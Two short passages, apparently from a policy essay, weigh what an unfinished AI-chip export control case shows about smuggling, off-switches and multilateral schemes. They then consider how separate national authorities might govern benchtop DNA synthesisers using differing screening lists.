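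One unfinished case is not enough to show that the arrangement will last or catch many smugglers. Commerce has not yet written its rule, and the Act's opponents may be right that buyers will turn to Huawei. The case is also no evidence of whether an authority would abuse an off-switch, because neither the Act nor Nvidia's programme provides one. Nobody has tried a multilateral scheme here, so the case doesn't show that such schemes fail.

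AI chips are also unusual in that one country's companies lead the market. The benchtop synthesiser industry is more international, so several exporting governments might each set up an authority through their own manufacturers. A hospital in country C that bought one machine from country A and another from country B could then have machines that use different lists, neither written in C.
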